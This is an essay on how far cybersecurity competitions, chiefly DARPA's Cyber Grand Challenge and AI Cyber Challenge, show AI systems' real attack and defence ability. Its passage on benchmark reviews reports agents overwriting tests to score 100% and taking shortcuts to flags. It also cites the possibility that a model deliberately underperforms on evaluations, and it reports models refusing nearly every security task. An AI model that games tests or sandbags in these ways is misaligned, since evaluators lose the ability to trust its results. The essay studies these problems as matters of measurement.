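# Whether prize competitions give trustworthy evidence about autonomous cyber attack and defence

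## The contests, the terms and the question

In cybersecurity competitions, entrants find, exploit or repair weaknesses in computer systems for points, and often for prize money. Hackers and students have held them since the 1990s, mostly for sport and training. DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, later ran two competitions for automated systems. The first was the Cyber Grand Challenge, an all-machine tournament that ended in 2016. The second was the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, whose entrants built systems around large language models. AI developers have also begun to enter their models in contests for human teams.

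People not involved in these contests often cite the results as measures of AI's ability to attack or defend real computer systems. How reliable a result is as such a measure depends on exactly what the entrants did.

### A flaw, its exploit and its repair

CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a written or unwritten security policy. Causes include programming mistakes and careless configuration. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, also applies the word to weak procedures and internal controls. Most contests deal only with vulnerabilities in software.

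MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a C program that asks for the user's last name and sets aside room for 20 characters, but never checks the length of the answer. If someone types "Very_very_long_last_name", which has 24 characters, the surplus spills into neighbouring memory that the program may need for something else. The program usually crashes, but an attacker who chooses the surplus carefully may be able to make the computer run their own instructions.

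An exploit is software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, which CERT/CC notes may be no more than demonstrating that the vulnerability exists. A proof of vulnerability, as contest organisers use the term, is close to this minimal kind of exploit. It is an input that demonstrably triggers the flaw, for example by crashing the program. The 24-character name is one. Getting from such an input to control of the machine can take much more work, because modern systems shuffle the addresses of programs in memory and prevent data from being executed as code. A long list of proofs of vulnerability therefore doesn't show that an entrant can break into anything.

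A patch is a change to the program that removes the vulnerability. Here it could be a line that rejects any name too long for the space. Even a repair this small can go wrong. MITRE warns of length checks that are off by one, and of a standard "safe" copying function that can leave text without its end marker. A patch that stopped the program from accepting names at all would prevent the crash too, so judges must also check that the program still works. CERT/CC distinguishes a product from its instances, so correcting a program's source code is a separate task from getting the correction onto every computer that runs it. A contest that scores changes to source code covers only the correction.

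### How machines look for flaws

The main technique is fuzzing, running a program on very many automatically varied inputs and watching for misbehaviour. A fuzzer would produce the overlong name almost at once. It does worse when triggering the flaw requires a condition that random variation seldom meets. In *SoK*, their study of the AI Cyber Challenge, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give examples such as inputs that must follow a complex file format or be compressed.

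A fuzzer needs a way into each part of a large program, so developers write fuzzing harnesses, small programs that each feed test inputs into one part. An organiser who supplies harnesses gives entrants some help, since each harness marks a place to look for bugs. The AI Cyber Challenge supplied harnesses and excluded projects without them from scoring.

A cyber reasoning system is a program that finds, proves and repairs software flaws without human help during a run. The term goes back at least to DARPA's *CGC Rules* (2014), which asked competitors to build a single unmanned system from fuzzing and other analysis techniques that had until then assisted human analysts. According to *PatchIsland* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), teams in the AI Cyber Challenge lost all contact with their systems after deploying them, so a single failure could halt a system for good.

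Language-model agents come from a different tradition, although a cyber reasoning system may contain several of them. A language model by itself only produces text, so to act it needs a scaffold, which is the tools, prompts and control code around it. The scaffold runs a loop in which the model proposes a command, the computer executes it, and the model uses the output to choose its next step. Anthropic, which entered its model Claude in seven competitions during 2025, gave it Kali Linux, an operating system that security testers use, and tools to read task files and submit answers on its own. Because a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, the staff also had Claude write summaries of its progress to a file. Claude worked much more slowly when a researcher copied tasks into a chat window by hand. The entrant in such a contest is the model together with its scaffold, and the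 same model could have produced a different result with another scaffold.

### Four kinds of contest

The most common format is the task-by-task capture-the-flag (CTF) contest, which players call "Jeopardy". *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes a set of artificial, self-contained problems. One task might offer a server with a weakness like the missing length check, another a badly encrypted message. Solving a task reveals a secret string, the flag, which the team submits for points. A task may carry a fixed number of points, lose value over time, or be worth more if few teams solve it. Teams cannot interfere with one another's targets.

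In an ordinary CTF, people compete using whatever software they like. When AI is involved, the rules on human help differ from event to event. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a student contest that allows three arrangements: people steering a model, agents working alone, and mixtures of the two. A flag looks the same whoever found it, so the organisers require conversation logs or records of the agent's actions, and they award nothing for a task if the record doesn't show how the flag was found. The 2025 scoring gave creativity 50% of the marks, solved tasks 30% and the final presentation 20%, so the list of winners only partly reflects hacking ability.

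In an attack-and-defence contest, entrants attack each other's services while repairing and running their own. Under the 2021 rules of iCTF, a long-running university contest, for example, each team's copy of each service is worth 50 points per round. If the service is running and nobody has broken into it, its owner gets all 50. If other teams have broken in, they split the points, so five successful attackers get ten each and the owner gets nothing. If the service is down, the teams whose copies still work share the points equally. Because the total per round is fixed, a team's score depends on how weak its rivals are as well as on its own skill.

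Unless someone checks that a defended service still works, teams could protect themselves by switching everything off. In ENOWARS, another contest of this type, a server stores flags through each service's normal functions, as a legitimate user would, and later retrieves them. Other organisers have dropped the requirement from the score. Order of the Overflow's *A New Order for a New Era*, a set of rules for the contest at the DEF CON hacker conference, allots 40% to attack, 40% to defence and 20% to a separate type of challenge, with nothing for uptime. "Defence" can therefore mean different things in different contests. Human teams normally play this format too, but the Cyber Grand Challenge used machines instead. According to DARPA's programme page *CGC*, it scored them on protecting their hosts, finding vulnerabilities and keeping software working.

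In a find-and-repair contest, each system receives software and returns proofs of vulnerability and patches, without attacking the other entrants. The main example is the AI Cyber Challenge, which gave more points for a patch than for a proof, on the reasoning that a repair saves developers more work. It also scored entrants' judgements on reports from other bug-finding tools. Most of the flaws were planted vulnerabilities, which organisers insert so that they know what there is to find, but entrants could also score with zero-days, real flaws that the software's maintainers did not know about. People may not help the systems during the run, but the organisers examine the patches by hand at the end.

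Live network defence is the type of contest most like an office job. Under the *Rules and Requirements* (2025) of the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (NCCDC), student teams take over a fictional business's network and keep it running while professional security testers attack it. Separate officials watch and grade the teams. NECCDL, which runs a similar student contest, gives half the points for keeping services up and half for business tasks that arrive during the event, then subtracts up to 50% of the possible total for successful attacks. The defenders are people, so an AI entry needs special arrangements. Anthropic's staff did not have time to retrain or update Claude, but they could try new prompts during the competition, which the builders of a cyber reasoning system cannot do.

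### Forecast of performance, or skill at the contest

A good contest result can be read as a forecast of real-world performance. On that reading, a system that finds flaws in a contest will find them in the software people use, and an agent that captures flags could help someone break into a company. The result can also be read more narrowly, as evidence of skill at the contest, in which case any broader claim needs separate evidence.

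Anthropic leans towards treating contest results as a forecast. It concluded from its competition entries that AI could tilt the balance towards attackers by automating the exploitation of basic vulnerabilities. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), at the research institute RAND, make a similar inference in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* from how agents handled a set of CTF tasks. There is a respectable case for this reasoning, because contests combine features that few laboratory tests have together. Anthropic points out that the tasks are new, human teams supply a baseline, the events last long enough to strain a model's memory, and the opponent adapts in live defence.

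The case for the narrower reading begins with how artificial the tasks are. Janse van Rensburg and Baker consider task-by-task CTFs less representative of real security work than attack-and-defence contests, although they think a careful choice of tasks can largely make up for it. A CTF player also knows that every task has a solution, which someone searching ordinary software for flaws can't assume. The scoring rules also encourage teams to make the changes that gain the most points for the least effort. Tirefire, an undated guide to collegiate cyber defence, lists such changes. The guide carries little authority, but the incentive would exist without it.

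Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether a low score in the AI Cyber Challenge reflected missing ability, a system outage or a choice of strategy, even though they had the code, the logs and the finalists' cooperation. They found high scores more informative, since something in the design must have worked.

Both readings can be right, but about different claims. Skill at finding memory errors in C programs with ready-made harnesses may well carry over to other C programs with harnesses. It is much less relevant to whether the same system could move through a company's network unnoticed.

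For defenders, the question is partly about money. Team Atlanta, one of the entrants in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, explains in *ATLANTIS* (2025) that DARPA required finalists to publish their systems' code and supported them in turning the systems into products. Buyers therefore see contest scores. But the finalists ran on clusters of cloud machines with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, whereas Zhang and colleagues point out that small development teams need something cheap that runs on a single computer. A buyer who treats the score as a forecast may pay for a tool that does not work in their own setting and, worse, may relax other precautions because of it.

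Buyers worry mainly that a score overstates a model's ability, but risk assessors, who judge whether a model is dangerous, worry mainly that the score is too low. AI developers already use contest-style tasks to assess this risk. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), for example, covers tests that range from single CTF tasks to simulated networks. A model may do badly because of poor elicitation, meaning that the testers did not get the best performance it is capable of. An attacker with a better scaffold might get more out of the same model. Risk assessors can also make the opposite error and restrict a useful model because it is good at puzzles.

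An evaluator does best to start by writing down the claim that the result is supposed to support. "This system found most of the planted flaws" and "this system will secure our software" need very different evidence. The rules come next, because they determine what earned points and what help the entrant had. Once these are clear, the evaluator can try to separate skill from reliability and strategy, and ask whether the entrant was tuned to the contest or had seen the tasks before. How far a ranking represents the state of the art depends on who entered and what the prize encouraged them to build. Later events outside the contest provide a check on the result that a scoreboard cannot. The evaluator can then decide what the result implies about dangerous capability and what the next contest should do differently.

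## What a contest result can and cannot establish

People mostly use contest results to support five kinds of claim: that something is possible, that a system has at least a certain level of ability, that one system is better than another, that ability is rising, or that a system lacks an ability. The same scoreboard can be strong evidence for one of these claims and almost no evidence for another.

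### Five claims and what each one needs

A contest needs only one success to show that something is possible. If a program finds an unknown flaw in widely used software without human help and produces an input that triggers it, then programs can do that, however many other entrants failed. The organisers must still supply a real instance of the task, enforce the ban on human help, and check that the entrant did what its score implies. A captured flag is a weak check because an entrant can get it through a shortcut. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) separates genuine solutions from shortcuts on Cybench, a popular set of tasks from past capture-the-flag contests. Across six models, the median share of captured flags that came from genuine solutions was only 62%.

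One success may be luck, so a claim about a system's level of ability requires more than one. The tasks must also be of known difficulty, for instance because human teams have tried them. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe successes as a lower bound on ability. A system that answers 60% of the questions in a standard set will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but it may not do as well on real work, which isn't drawn from the set. The bound is also loose when there are few tasks. If a system solves 12 of 20 tasks randomly sampled from a larger pool, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on the pool runs from about 39% to 78%. For 300 of 500 tasks, it runs from 56% to 64%. Organisers who pick tasks for variety or entertainment haven't drawn a random sample, so even the wider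 interval understates the uncertainty.

Comparing two systems requires giving both the same tasks and resources, with enough tasks or repeated runs to rule out luck. Luck can decide first place even in a large contest. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) discusses the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which 160 submitted models predicted life outcomes for 15-year-olds. When researchers repeatedly resampled the test data, the top-ranked model for school grades changed more than half the time.

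A contest result also depends on each system's budget and scaffold. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested several models on Cybench with a spending limit per attempt. At a limit of $2.10, DeepSeek v4 Flash scored 86.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 76.2%. If only the DeepSeek solutions that cost $0.80 or less are counted, its score falls to 76.1%, roughly equal to Opus's at the $2.10 limit. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) found that the pairing of model and scaffold changed performance in attack-and-defence contests by a factor of up to 2.6.

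To show that ability is rising, a contest has to keep something constant between two dates. DARPA faced this problem long before its security contests. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the agency had funded years of AI research that fell short of its promises, and in the late 1980s it adopted shared tasks with hidden test data to tell whether there was any progress. The best-known descendant of that idea is ImageNet, an image-recognition contest in which the reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Reusing the same images for years let researchers tune their models to them. When another group rebuilt the test set from scratch, the models did 11% to 14% worse but kept the same ranking, so the evidence of progress held up better than the scores.

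Organisers who write fresh tasks each year avoid the tuning, but a higher score may then only mean that the tasks were easier, unless they also run an old system on the new tasks. Changes in a model's safeguards can also distort a trend. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of Cybench and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.4%, because Sol refused 90.6% of attempts.

### Why failure is weaker evidence

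Claims that an ability is absent are by far the hardest to support. Claude Fable 5 scored 0% on Cybench because it refused all 117 attempts before using a single tool, so the score is not evidence about its hacking skill. A poor scaffold can also hide a model's ability. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (flaws like the unchecked last name) in the CyberSecEval 2 test. When researchers on Project Naptime gave it a better scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. *Frontier Lag* (2026) points out that without an account of how a model's capabilities were elicited, a claim about them is really a claim about a testing configuration.

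Failure in a contest supports the conclusion that an ability is absent only if nearly every system with that ability would succeed. That requires varied entrants, strong scaffolds, generous budgets, and no refusals or outages. Even a large field may not be enough. All 160 models in the Fragile Families Challenge predicted life outcomes badly; the best score on any outcome was 0.23, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Freiesleben and Zezulka still decline to conclude that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. The data covered few families (4,242) for the number of features recorded (12,942), and later interviews revealed influences that the survey had not recorded.

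Once the organisers have ruled out cheating and faulty scoring, a success has few explanations other than that the system has the ability being tested, but a system that has the ability can still fail for many reasons. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model might underperform on purpose, and they conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on ability. They are right that evaluations cannot prove such a bound, but a failure after months of skilled effort is still some evidence that the ability is absent, and they accept that a weaker claim can be enough for some purposes. If the worry is human misuse, evaluators need only be better than the attackers at drawing out what the model can do.

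### Construct, external and predictive validity

One way a score can mislead is by lacking construct validity, which means the test doesn't measure the ability it is supposed to measure. A score for "finding vulnerabilities" has this problem if it depends mostly on which teams' cloud machines stayed up.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether benchmarks with the same label measure the same ability, by comparing how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they didn't. The benchmarks may all be measuring one general ability, or the labels may be too vague to distinguish abilities. The study left out multi-turn tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about agents in hacking contests,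 but it is a good reason to distrust a label such as "offensive skill" until someone has tested it.

External validity is whether a result holds outside the conditions of the test. *AgentLSD* (2026) points out that CTF tasks are artificial, which weakens their external validity, but that they have an objective success condition and anyone can rerun them. Results can also vary widely between kinds of security test. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, most of whom work at a security company, report about 70% success on questions of security knowledge, 20% to 40% in multi-step attack-and-defence contests, and 22% against robots. They say they cannot yet guarantee that such benchmarks correspond to what security jobs demand. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) warns that a test may work well for people but not for machines. A person who can solve a difficult encryption puzzle can presumably also follow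 a simple checklist, but we shouldn't assume that a model can.

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* argues that evaluators should be concerned above all with predictive validity, which is whether scores forecast later performance. Construct validity doesn't guarantee predictive validity. A contest might measure the quality of patches accurately but still poorly predict how many flaws get fixed, if software maintainers distrust patches written by machines.

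### Validating the interpretation

Educational testing theory offers a method for deciding what a contest result can establish. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, treats the interpretation of a score as an argument that leads from the score to a conclusion or decision through inferences and assumptions. Validating the interpretation means showing that this argument is plausible. On this view, a contest can be called valid or invalid only in relation to a specific conclusion someone wants to draw from it.

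*Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) illustrates the point with the PSA blood test. The test is reliable, and its results are strongly associated with prostate cancer. But doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because PSA levels are often high in men without cancer, which leads to needless biopsies. The test remains useful for monitoring patients after treatment.

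Cook and Hatala set out four inferences from Kane's later work. Suppose a security manager reads that a system found 60% of the planted flaws in a contest, and wants to buy it. The manager is then assuming four things:

1. Scoring: the judges gave credit for real finds and only for those.
2. Generalisation: the system would find about 60% of other flaws planted under the same rules.
3. Extrapolation: it would do similarly well on the company's own code, which may have no fuzzing harnesses and different kinds of mistakes.
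4. Decision: buying it is worthwhile, given the price, the false alarms and what else the money could pay for.

Kane (2013) warned in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* that strong evidence for one part of an argument does not make up for weakness in another. He also complained that without guidance researchers tend to collect whatever evidence is easiest to get. The remedy is to start with the most doubtful assumption, which for this manager is probably extrapolation, but organisers mostly have evidence about scoring.

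Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that the parts may also fail to connect. The manager might, for example, also have a pilot study in which programmers fixed flaws faster with the vendor's product. Both results could be sound. But if the product uses a cheaper model than the contest entry did, and staff filter its reports before programmers see them, the contest and the pilot tested different systems. The pilot may justify the purchase by itself, in which case the contest result adds little.

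Some theorists treat validity as a property of the test, which is valid if the ability it is meant to measure causes the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two views as complementary. That seems right, because a conclusion about ability, however carefully worded, is unsupported if ability has no influence on the scores.

### What reviews of AI benchmarks have found

A benchmark resembles a contest in that it has a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, but it involves no event. Reynolds credits Raji and colleagues with arguing in 2021 that broad claims about benchmarks routinely went beyond the specific tasks behind them.

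In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Just over half (53.4%) gave evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most of the rankings came with no indication of how much was due to chance. Reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two people coded, so the percentages are approximate, but only a very large error would change the finding that most papers lacked these statistical checks.

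Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, looked at ten benchmarks for AI agents and asked two things. Can an agent succeed if and only if it has the ability in question? And does a passing score mean that it succeeded? Seven benchmarks failed on the first count, seven failed on the second, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. Some of the errors are startling:

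- On the airline tasks of τ-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38%, because those tasks were impossible by design and success meant leaving the database unchanged. It beat an agent built on GPT-4o.
- On SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100% without solving anything.
- CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, gave credit for one type of attack if a certain command appeared in the database log, whether or not the command had run. Fixing this and other flaws removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points.

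Errors can also make a system's score too low. Websites used in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, had changed since its release, and this lowered a leading agent's score on one section by 28 points.

### How far a win should change a belief

Bayes' rule shows how much such errors matter. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a system can do a certain job in the field. The system enters a contest, which it wins if it reaches a pass mark set in advance. A system that can do the job wins 80% of the time, and one that can't do it wins 40% of the time.

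In a hypothetical group of 100 systems like this one, 30 can do the job and 70 can't. The winners include 24 of the capable systems and 28 of the others. Since 24 of the 52 winners are capable, a win raises the evaluator's belief that the system can do the job from 30% to 46%, so it is still more likely than not that the system can't. Only six of the 48 losers are capable, so a loss lowers that belief from 30% to 12.5%.

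The next table keeps the 30% and the 80% and varies how often incapable systems win.

| Chance that an incapable system wins | Belief after a win | Belief after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 36% | 18% |
| 40% | 46% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 63% | 10% |
| 5% | 87% | 8% |
| 1% | 97% | 8% |

If incapable systems would win 80% of the time, as often as capable ones, a win is no evidence of capability. If they would win only 1% of the time, a win is nearly conclusive evidence. Faulty scoring raises this rate, as does contamination, when entrants have already seen the tasks or their solutions. An evaluator can estimate the rate roughly by asking how a plain fuzzer, or a program that does nothing, would have scored. If winning means coming first, the rate also depends on the rivals, because somebody comes first even when none of the entrants can do the job.

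In the original example, the loss is stronger evidence than the win because it divides the odds by three, while the win only doubles them. This follows from the assumption that capable systems win 80% of the time, so it does not contradict what Barnett and Thiergart say about failure. Outages, bad scaffolds and refusals lower that rate. If capable systems win only half the time and incapable ones 5% of the time, a win raises the estimated probability that a system is capable from 30% to 81%, and a loss lowers it only to 18%. A model that refuses every task would have lost whether or not it had the ability, so its score of zero should leave the estimate at 30%.

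## The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge and how its rules shaped the result

DARPA published the data from every round of the Cyber Grand Challenge, so anyone can work out how a program that did nothing would have scored. Two separate calculations put such a program in third place, which carried a $750,000 prize. This result is due to both the machines' limited ability to attack and the scoring rules.

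### Seven machines on a simplified operating system

The contest had a budget of $55 million, according to the Communications of the ACM. The field shrank from 104 teams at the start in 2014 to 28 in the main qualifying event of June 2015 and seven in the final, held in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016, according to the University of Virginia's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, a page from one of the competing groups. The qualifying event eliminated at least one capable system. Each machine had 24 hours to work on 131 programs. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) reports that the security company's machine found vulnerabilities in 65 of them and rewrote 94, but came ninth because of a fatal flaw.

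For the final, the organisers supplied 82 new programs, each a small network service with planted vulnerabilities, and gave them out as compiled code without the source. The services ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA had built for the contest. Ordinary programs make requests of the operating system, such as opening a file, through system calls. Linux has more than 300 of these. DECREE had seven, which let a program stop, send data, receive data, wait for data, obtain memory, release memory and get random numbers. It had no files at all. Team Shellphish (2017), in *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, an account by one of the finalists, reports that many of its members thought DECREE did more than anything else to make the contest possible with the technology of the time. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, by a company that helped build another finalist, adds that the restriction also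 made the hacking machines useless if they ever escaped. (Trail of Bits later rewrote the programs for Linux so that researchers could test their own tools on them.)

The final ran for 96 rounds over about nine hours. In each round the machines could download the services in play and submit patches, network filters and proofs of vulnerability. The organisers launched the attacks on the machines' behalf, and an air gap separated the machines from their makers.

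In the qualifying event, a crash was enough to prove a vulnerability, but the final required one of two stronger types of proof. The first had to crash the service while controlling most of the address of the next instruction, as an attacker would to take over the machine. The second had to read four consecutive bytes from a page of secret data. Shellphish's machine, Mechanical Phish, found exploitable crashes in over 40 services but produced working exploits for only 15, partly because of bugs in its own code. In one respect, programs in the final were easier to attack than those on a modern computer, because DECREE by default let programs execute data on the stack, the area of memory that most of the successful attacks hit.

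### The scoring formula

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, describe how they and the other organisers designed the scoring. In each round, each team received points for its copy of each service:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

- Availability ran from 0 to 1. It was the lower of two marks, one for passing tests of the service's functions and one for performance, which fell if a patch used extra memory, time or disk space. The first 5% of extra memory or running time was free.
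- Security was 2 if no rival proved a vulnerability in the team's copy during the round, and 1 if any rival did.
- Evaluation was 1 + n/6, where n is how many of the six rivals the team successfully attacked through that service.

The maximum was therefore 400 points per service per round. Price and colleagues multiplied the terms to signal that excelling at only one would not be enough to win. But a team that submitted nothing kept an availability of about 1, so it received 200 points for every service that nobody broke into and 100 for the others.

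The qualifying event did not have this loophole, because the organisers ran their own "reference exploits" against every submission, and a team that returned the original program scored zero. They dropped these exploits for the final because teams would keep changing their patches, and exploits written in advance would probably stop working. Price and colleagues concede that keeping the reference exploits might have given teams more reason to defend and would have better shown their patching ability.

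The other important rule penalised patching. When a team replaced a service, that service's availability fell to zero for one round, during which rivals could download the new version and look for flaws in it. The organisers meant the penalty to imitate the harm that downtime causes in real use.

### When a patch was worth installing

A service that nobody is attacking earns its owner 200 points in a round, but it earns nothing in a round when the owner installs a patch. The patch then saves 100 points in each later round in which it stops an attack that would have worked, so it has to do this in two rounds to make up for the lost points. If a rival is already breaking in, the unpatched service earns only 100 points, and one round of protection makes up the loss.

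The length of the attacks therefore matters. Totals of the public round data in *the only winning move* (fuzyll, 2016) imply that an average service was in play for about 17 rounds. Services that at least one team exploited were under successful attack for about 13 of them. The next table shows what a team would earn from one service over 17 rounds, assuming that the team's patches are perfect, that it launches no attacks, and that any attack against it begins in the fifth round and continues to the end.

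| Policy | Points if nobody attacks | Points if a rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Never patch | 3,400 | 2,100 |
| Patch before any attack | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Patch straight after the first successful attack | 3,400 | 3,100 |

Patching early beats waiting for an attack only if the chance of an attack is above two in three. Team Shellphish expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the services, because machines had crashed roughly that share of the programs in the qualifying event. It therefore had its system, Mechanical Phish, patch nearly everything at once. The finalists exploited only 20 of the 82 services, or 24%, so waiting would have been better. But a machine that waited could not easily tell when someone had broken in.

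At 24%, early patching would still have beaten never patching if the patches had been perfect, but Mechanical Phish's were not. It produced patches for 78 services, then withdrew ten because they broke the service and seven because they slowed it too much. A timing bug also made it submit several patches for the same service, each causing more downtime. Team Shellphish estimates that it lost around 17,000 points from downtime alone.

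Team Shellphish recalculated the final with different patching policies for its system, Mechanical Phish, which had come third. It would have come second with 267,065 points if it had never patched, and first with 271,506 if it had patched each service only after attacking rivals through it. The team calls this "all fantasy", since every team could correct its mistakes in hindsight. Still, the recalculation moved Mechanical Phish from third to first by changing its patching policy, with the same bug finder and exploits, so the final ranking is poor evidence that Mayhem, the winner, was technically better.

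### The result, and how an inactive entrant would have placed

The table gives the final scores, along with fuzyll's estimate of the score for an entrant that does nothing. The ranks for each scoring term come from *A League of Extraordinary Machines* (Davidson, 2017), a presentation by a leader of the team behind Xandra. The last column gives Team Shellphish's count of the services each machine exploited.

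| System | Points | Security rank | Evaluation rank | Availability rank | Services exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| *Inactive entrant* | *258,500* | | | | *0* |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
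| Crspy | 236,248 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

The last-placed machine scored 12.5% less than the winner, Mayhem. (The Communications of the ACM gives the gap as less than 11%, which doesn't fit the published scores.) Most of the points came from services that nobody attacked, so the narrow spread doesn't show that the machines were almost equally good. Mayhem got 47% of a possible 568,800 points. An entrant that connected to the game and then did nothing would have got 45%, which is more than five of the seven finalists got.

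Team Shellphish's estimate for an inactive entrant is lower, at 255,678, because it assumes that once anyone had exploited a service, the attacks never stopped. That score would still have narrowly taken third place, but both estimates are probably a little high. As fuzyll points out, some exploits may have failed only because every rival had patched, and these would have worked on an unpatched machine. An undefended machine would also have given its rivals extra evaluation points. Finally, fuzyll assumes perfect availability. With the lowest availability that any team received for unpatched services, the inactive entrant would have scored just under 254,000 and come fourth. Even so, a prize-winning score required no ability to find or fix anything.

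Neither fuzyll nor *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, a post on the security blog Shostack + Friends, blames the organisers. fuzyll thinks the result reflects how hard the problem was and how incomplete the machines were. The blog calls it a coincidence of the teams' scores that would have been hard to foresee. They have a point, because an inactive entrant would have scored only 142,200 if attackers had broken into every service in every round. But who was to blame for the baseline doesn't affect how much a place in the ranking proves. The number of services exploited is better evidence of attacking skill, because an inactive entrant would have exploited none.

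Measurement noise also affected the lower places. When a service first appeared, before anyone could patch it, all teams ran identical copies and should have received the same availability marks. Team Shellphish found that the averages ranged from 0.9985 for Jima to 0.9824 for Mechanical Phish. It calculated that swapping the luck of the most and least fortunate teams could make up a 3.2% difference in total score. That is more than the gap between second and third place, but too little to overturn Mayhem's lead.

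Mayhem won even though it stopped working for much of the later game. fuzyll describes about 30 idle rounds at the end, because Mayhem was taking too long to receive data, while Team Shellphish reports that Mayhem was offline for most of the second half and captured its last flag in round 49. The outage barely reduced Mayhem's lead. After the first 49 rounds it was about 9,600 points ahead of Xandra. In the remaining 47 it earned 127,828 points, almost exactly what an inactive entrant would have earned (128,200). Xandra kept working throughout and earned 129,451, which narrowed the gap by only about 1,600 points.

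The contest hardly penalised Mayhem for stopping halfway through, though a company would regard the same failure in its own security system as serious. Mayhem's low ranks for security and evaluation, on the other hand, understate how well it performed while running, because they cover the whole game. Before it went down, Mayhem had exploited ten services, more than any rival had by then.

### What the three leading machines did

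According to Team Shellphish, every finalist used the free fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop. The three leading teams combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, which treats a program's input as an unknown. The tool follows the program and records the conditions an input must meet to reach a certain point, such as containing the right password. A solver then finds an input that meets them. This gets past checks that a fuzzer would almost never pass by guessing. But it is slow, and large programs have too many paths to follow them all, so it works best when a fuzzer has already found promising places to start.

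Mayhem's team leader reports that fuzzing found 67% of its bugs and symbolic execution 33%, although symbolic execution often did earlier work that helped fuzzing. Brumley (2018) explains in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that Mayhem produced several patched versions of a service, some with general protections and some with extra checks where it had found a bug. It then measured each version on tests it had generated itself. If a patch added more than 5% overhead, Mayhem might keep running the flawed original unless it detected signs of an attack. Team Shellphish counted only ten services that Mayhem patched, which helps to explain why Mayhem came first for availability and sixth for security.

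Xandra's strength was defence. It moved blocks of instructions to new places in memory, so that an exploit written for the original program would miss its target, and it checked where the program was about to jump. Davidson reports that rivals got past these defences on only one service in one round. But they took flags from Xandra on 14 services, so nearly all of its losses must have come while it was running unprotected versions of those services.

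Xandra made good use of recorded network traffic to find bugs. The organisers supplied thousands of sample sessions per service, but many were useless when replayed unchanged because the service issued a new random login code each time. According to GrammaTech, a modified fuzzer spotted the old codes, substituted new ones and kept the sessions that reached unexplored parts of the program. A company has recordings like these for services it runs, but an outside attacker usually doesn't.

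Mechanical Phish was the best at turning crashes into exploits, and captured 402 flags to Mayhem's 187. One component changed a crashing input one byte at a time to find which bytes controlled the processor. Another did the same job by symbolic execution, which was slower but handled harder cases, and a third looked for secret data leaking from services that didn't crash. Its defence relied on general protections, such as scrambling the return addresses that attackers try to overwrite. The team also planned repairs for individual flaws but never finished them, partly because it was short of people and partly because it feared replacing the same service too many times.

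### Design choices that answered the scoring

That last decision was the opposite of what the organisers wanted. Price and colleagues hoped for patches that corrected the flaw itself, and they penalised extra memory and running time to discourage blanket protections. But the services were so small that one extra page of memory could reduce the availability score to zero, so the organisers left some room by padding each program with an unnecessary PDF file and a pointless calculation on it. Teams could discover this during practice, delete the padding and use the savings to offset the overhead of blanket protections. Mechanical Phish also sped up the programs, most of which the organisers had compiled without the usual optimisations, so its patches often added no net overhead. Its protections did make attacks harder, but the savings that offset their overhead came from the way the organisers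 had built the programs.

Other choices had still less to do with security:

- Because rivals could download patches, Mechanical Phish added code to its own that made a common analysis tool hang. (It also broke parts of the live display for the audience.) Several teams put secret back doors in their patches, to punish anyone who copied them.
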